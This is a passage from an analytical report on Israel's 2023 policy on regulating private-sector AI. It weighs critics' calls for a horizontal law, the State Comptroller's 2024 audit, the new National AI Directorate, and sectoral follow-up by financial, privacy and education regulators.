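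The critics wanted the Justice Ministry to take charge of any framework law, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry. The drafters had no power to arrange this, since Resolution 212 had given the lead on AI policy to the innovation minister. The Justice Ministry did co-write the policy, which partly meets their objection. The critics also disliked the idea that rights and innovation conflict, and argued that clear rules help companies by showing them which products to avoid. The final version's account of responsible innovation is closer to their view than the minister's 2022 language of "balance" was.

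The critics wanted a horizontal law in addition to sectoral rules, which they expected to fit the problems of each field more closely. Their examples of sectoral rules include New York City's requirement for independent bias audits of hiring software and an Illinois law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI will assess their video interviews. The horizontal law would add bans, disclosure duties and rights for people affected by automated decisions. Without it, they expected gaps and contradictions, as did the Tachlith Institute.

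This is their strongest proposal because it answers the drafters' main objection. A horizontal law could set a few minimum duties, such as telling people when a machine helped make a decision about them, and leave the details to each regulator. The drafters relied on a coordination center to prevent gaps and contradictions, but the center cannot order regulators to act.

The two sides were closer on timing. The critics accepted soft regulation as a temporary stage, provided the government used the time to draft legislation. They also wanted it to immediately start updating the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement. The periodic review in the final policy falls short of these demands.

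## Has the policy been carried out?

Officials have carried out parts of the AI Policy. For it to work as the drafters intended, the government had to adopt it, so that regulators outside the innovation ministry would have an instruction to follow. The ministry also had to open and fund the AI Policy Coordination Center to help those regulators. When the State Comptroller reported in November 2024, the government had not adopted the policy, although Akunis had promised to seek a decision to do so, and there is no sign that it has adopted it since. The ministry opened a center in March 2024, but a new body in the Prime Minister's Office has since taken over the lead on AI.

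### What the center was supposed to do

The IAPP describes three layers: the existing regulators, the center that coordinates them, and a steering committee that guides the center. The center's tasks are to:

- map how companies use AI and lead the work of putting the policy into practice
- help regulators plan together, so that their rules do not overlap or contradict each other
- advise a regulator on whether its field needs new rules and help it develop them
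- advise the government on updating the policy, and monitor progress
- coordinate Israel's representatives in international talks on AI rules and standards
- develop tools for responsible AI and share them with regulators and the public
- run forums with industry, academia and civil society.

None of these tasks includes making a decision. For example, if the banking supervisor and the insurance regulator both wanted companies to explain automated refusals but defined "explanation" differently, the center could suggest a common definition but could not require either regulator to use it.

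According to Hayadan, the steering committee would recommend a national strategy to the innovation minister, advise on the center's annual work plan and suggest goals. Goldschmidt compared the center to Britain's AI office, which also belongs to a ministry for science and technology, but said the center's scope and authority might differ. He thought coordination might be quicker in Israel, which has fewer executive bodies than larger countries.

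### Early doubts

The Israel Tech Policy Institute saw advantages in a flexible policy but thought it would work only if the government paid for it. When the institute wrote its primer, the government had not yet allocated the money for the center, and recruitment had barely begun. On 22 December 2023 the government exempted the job of heading a new AI division from the usual civil service tender. The institute took the exemption as a sign of the job's seniority but pointed out that it also made a political appointment possible.

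The institute accepted soft regulation for a period of rapid change but wanted legislation in the long term. It attributed the preference for soft tools partly to the government's difficulty in passing laws quickly. Reform of the privacy law, for example, had proceeded in narrow steps since 2011. Israel might therefore still have no AI law even if the drafters had recommended one.

The IAPP article was more skeptical. Under the policy, regulators depend on a non-regulatory body for knowledge, tools and resources. The health and education ministries, the banking supervisor and the consumer protection authority would all need new skills and more money, at a time when Israel was at war. Only the Privacy Protection Authority, the article said, might already have the skills. It also warned that regulators without specific legal powers over AI might avoid enforcing anything.

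The article predicted that contracts with foreign customers would do the most to make Israeli companies use AI responsibly, and that the policy would have only a "marginal impact". This is plausible for exporters, but such contracts do little to protect customers of companies that sell only in Israel.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The most thorough official review is the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a special report on the country's preparedness. Auditors worked from June 2023 to March 2024 at the innovation, defense and finance ministries, the Innovation Authority, the National Security Council and the committee that plans and funds higher education, with further checks at the National Digital Agency.

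Most of the audit deals with budgets, computing and research, with only one short chapter on regulation. The auditors did not examine the banking supervisor or any other financial regulator, so their findings do not show whether regulators were following the policy. The final version of the policy also came out only about three months before the fieldwork ended, although the comptroller included replies ministries sent as late as October 2024.

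The comptroller found that the government had not approved the policy's principles and that Israel lagged behind the EU, which already had an AI law. Two ministries disputed the comparison. In the comptroller's full Hebrew report, the innovation ministry replied that regulating AI sector by sector was a professional decision that three successive ministers had endorsed. The Justice Ministry repeated the drafters' warning against rules unique to Israel.

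The ministries had a point, because the lack of a general law was a choice and not simply a delay. But their argument does not explain why the government had not approved their preferred policy. The Justice Ministry itself still wanted the government to adopt the recommendations.

The innovation ministry maintained that the document had weight even without a new decision, because the government had already assigned the minister to lead AI policy. That assignment gives the minister authority to publish the document, but it does not oblige a banking supervisor to follow it.

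The ministry also said that publishing the policy helped Israel in international comparisons. The Tortoise index, which ranks countries on AI, offers some support for this. Israel was 47th for government strategy in 2023, according to Goldschmidt, and 32nd in 2024, according to the State Comptroller. But the strategy score also reflects government spending, and Israel's overall rank fell from seventh to ninth.

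Hila Haddad-Chmelnik, the ministry's director general when it published the draft, told the auditors that she had expected intensive work to continue after the change of government. She said the delay of about a year in finishing the final version did not reflect the urgency of the subject.

Regulation also received little money. According to the full report, the budget agreement for the first phase of the government's AI spending was worth NIS 517 million, of which NIS 4 million, or less than 1%, was for regulation. In September 2024 the participating bodies signed a second agreement, worth about NIS 500 million for 2024 to 2027, with regulation and ethics among its main subjects.

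The comptroller praised the ministry for bringing other bodies into the work on regulation and for setting up the center, which belongs to a new AI division. In August 2024 the ministry said it was still recruiting staff for the division. The comptroller was therefore praising the center's opening, and there is little evidence yet about the quality of its advice. The policy is also not the only reason the center exists, because Resolution 173 had already ordered one.

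### What the comptroller advised

The State Comptroller told the innovation and justice ministries to update the principles and submit them for government approval. The ministries should also examine whether Israel needs legislation like the EU's or sectoral rules based on specific risks, as in the United States, Britain and Australia. The comptroller considered one or the other necessary to protect the public from misuse of AI. The comptroller complained that the policy had not led to binding rules of either kind, but did not reject the drafters' approach, since they had recommended sectoral rules.

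One reason for an update was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Israel signed in September 2024. According to the full report, the convention applies mainly to public bodies but also requires states to deal with risks from private companies. States must assess the risks to human rights and give people a way to complain to the authorities. In suitable cases, people should know they are dealing with AI and be able to appeal to a human.

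The convention leaves states considerable freedom in how they meet their obligations, which the comptroller describes as essential for Israel. Signing it does not by itself create duties for Israeli companies. But if Israel ratifies the convention, the government will have to show how it protects people from harmful private uses of AI, and the AI Policy's voluntary principles may not be enough.

### The "dead letter"

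The comptroller most harshly criticized a different document, the national AI program that Farkash-Hacohen launched in July 2022 with targets for research, industry and the use of AI in government. The Hebrew abstract of the audit calls the program a "dead letter", because the ministry did not carry it out after the change of government. The English abstract says it "remains ineffective".

This verdict does not apply to the AI Policy, which the innovation ministry finished and published. A change of government ended the broader 2022 program but not the AI Policy. The finance ministry told the auditors that it did not even recognize the program. In March 2024 the innovation ministry said that it was working only on the subjects the government had assigned to it, which included regulation and ethics.

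### A new body in the Prime Minister's Office

In November 2024, soon after the audit, the Prime Minister's Office called the innovation ministry's leading role into question by proposing its own national AI council, according to CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI*. The proposal would have amended Resolution 173 and moved the regulatory center from the ministry to the council. The council was to start with five staff positions and NIS 7 million for 2025 and 2026.

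CTech described the center as "planned", although the comptroller had reported that it opened in March. A year later, *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's guide to AI rules around the world, still called it "proposed". These descriptions may be out of date, and the comptroller's account is better evidence because the auditors worked inside the ministry. But two outside observers had apparently not noticed the center, which suggests that it had not become the prominent source of guidance the drafters wanted.

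On 21 September 2025 the government approved Resolution 3375, which created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective*, the directorate coordinates and guides the government's work on AI, and its head reports directly to the prime minister. The institute puts the directorate's budget at NIS 13 million for the rest of 2025 and NIS 120 million for 2026. Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025) gives a total of NIS 120 million for the two years.

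Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, to head the directorate. According to JNS's *Netanyahu appoints general to lead national AI initiative*, the directorate's job includes preparing and carrying out a national strategy that covers regulation, research and infrastructure. This overlaps with the innovation minister's role under Resolution 212 and with the steering committee's task of recommending a strategy. It is unclear whether the coordination center moved to the directorate, or who heads the center now.

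The government has since made at least two more decisions on AI. In May 2026 it approved the directorate's preliminary work plan, according to JNS's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026). On 16 June it approved a national program that includes a target of 100,000 processing units, a national quantum computer, worker training and a national AI institute, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). Ynet News' *Government Approves National Artificial Intelligence Plan* also lists better public services and a focus on AI for cybersecurity and physical systems.

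Neither report mentions adopting the AI Policy or regulating private companies. News summaries can omit minor provisions, but regulation was evidently not one of the program's main subjects. In *חזון ה-AI של ישראל*, published in August, Asaf Gilad (2026) of the business newspaper Globes counted the program as the country's fourth national AI program and described it as mostly minor steps without a detailed budget. In November the news site NEWSru.co.il reported the announcement of the national AI institute, which will operate within the directorate.

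The 2023 document remains the government's published policy on private-sector AI. In November 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still presented it as Israel's approach in a list of the country's AI rules and guidance. The list includes no AI statute or revised version of the policy, though it might not include bills still before the Knesset.

### Finance as a test of the sectoral method

Officials have followed the sectoral method furthest in finance. An inter-ministerial team that included the four financial regulators published its final report in December 2025. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the team recommends regulating AI according to risk, with particular attention to high-risk uses. The report covers explanations, disclosure to customers, human involvement, privacy, discrimination and accountability. It also includes governance and risk-management tools for financial institutions.

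The most definite recommendation is that a bank, insurer or investment firm should remain responsible for any AI system it uses, even if another company supplied it. For example, a bank that bought a biased credit-scoring model could not avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier. It would therefore have a reason to test the model before buying it and to demand information about how it works.

The report is not binding, and Morrison Foerster lists it among principles, studies and recommendations. Each regulator would have to put the team's advice into its own instructions before enforcing it. But the regulators helped write the report, so they are more likely to use it than a list of principles sent by another ministry.

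Finance also shows how slow the sectoral method can be. The drafters had hoped that regulators would act faster than the Knesset, but non-binding recommendations for this one sector came two years after the final policy. The EU took about three years to turn its proposal into a binding law for many sectors, although the law's duties on credit scoring do not apply yet.

The AI Policy probably influenced the finance report, which deals with at least six of the policy's seven challenges and shares its approach to risk. But the Justice Ministry had commissioned a study of AI in finance before the 2022 draft appeared, and banks were already using algorithms to assess credit, so financial regulators would probably have had to address the subject anyway. The policy probably helped by giving them a shared list of problems and discouraging them from waiting for a general law.

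### Privacy and education

The Privacy Protection Authority also issued a draft guideline in May 2025 on what it expects of organizations that use AI, including limits on collecting personal data from websites, according to White & Case. In February 2026 it published a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, methods of using data while revealing less about individuals. It has also issued advice for people who use generative AI for personal purposes and may type sensitive information into it, according to Morrison Foerster.

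The draft guideline quotes the AI Policy, so the policy had some influence on it, but the authority could have issued the same guidance under the privacy law without the policy. The authority's work supports the IAPP's view that this regulator was the best prepared, but it is weaker evidence that the policy can influence regulators with less experience of technology.

Education officials have used two of the tools the drafters favored, experiments and sandboxes. In March 2024 the education ministry's director general appointed a subcommittee to work on a system for regulating innovation in schools, including the use of AI in research papers and exams. The subcommittee's tasks included approving a regulatory sandbox, according to the comptroller's full report. The ministry was also running a pilot that let students use the internet and AI tools in the final school exam in data studies.

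The AI Policy probably did not prompt this work. The comptroller does not connect the two. The policy was written for the private sector, while the education ministry was mainly deciding how its own schools should teach and test. Students had begun using chatbots, so the ministry needed rules for exams regardless of what the innovation ministry recommended.
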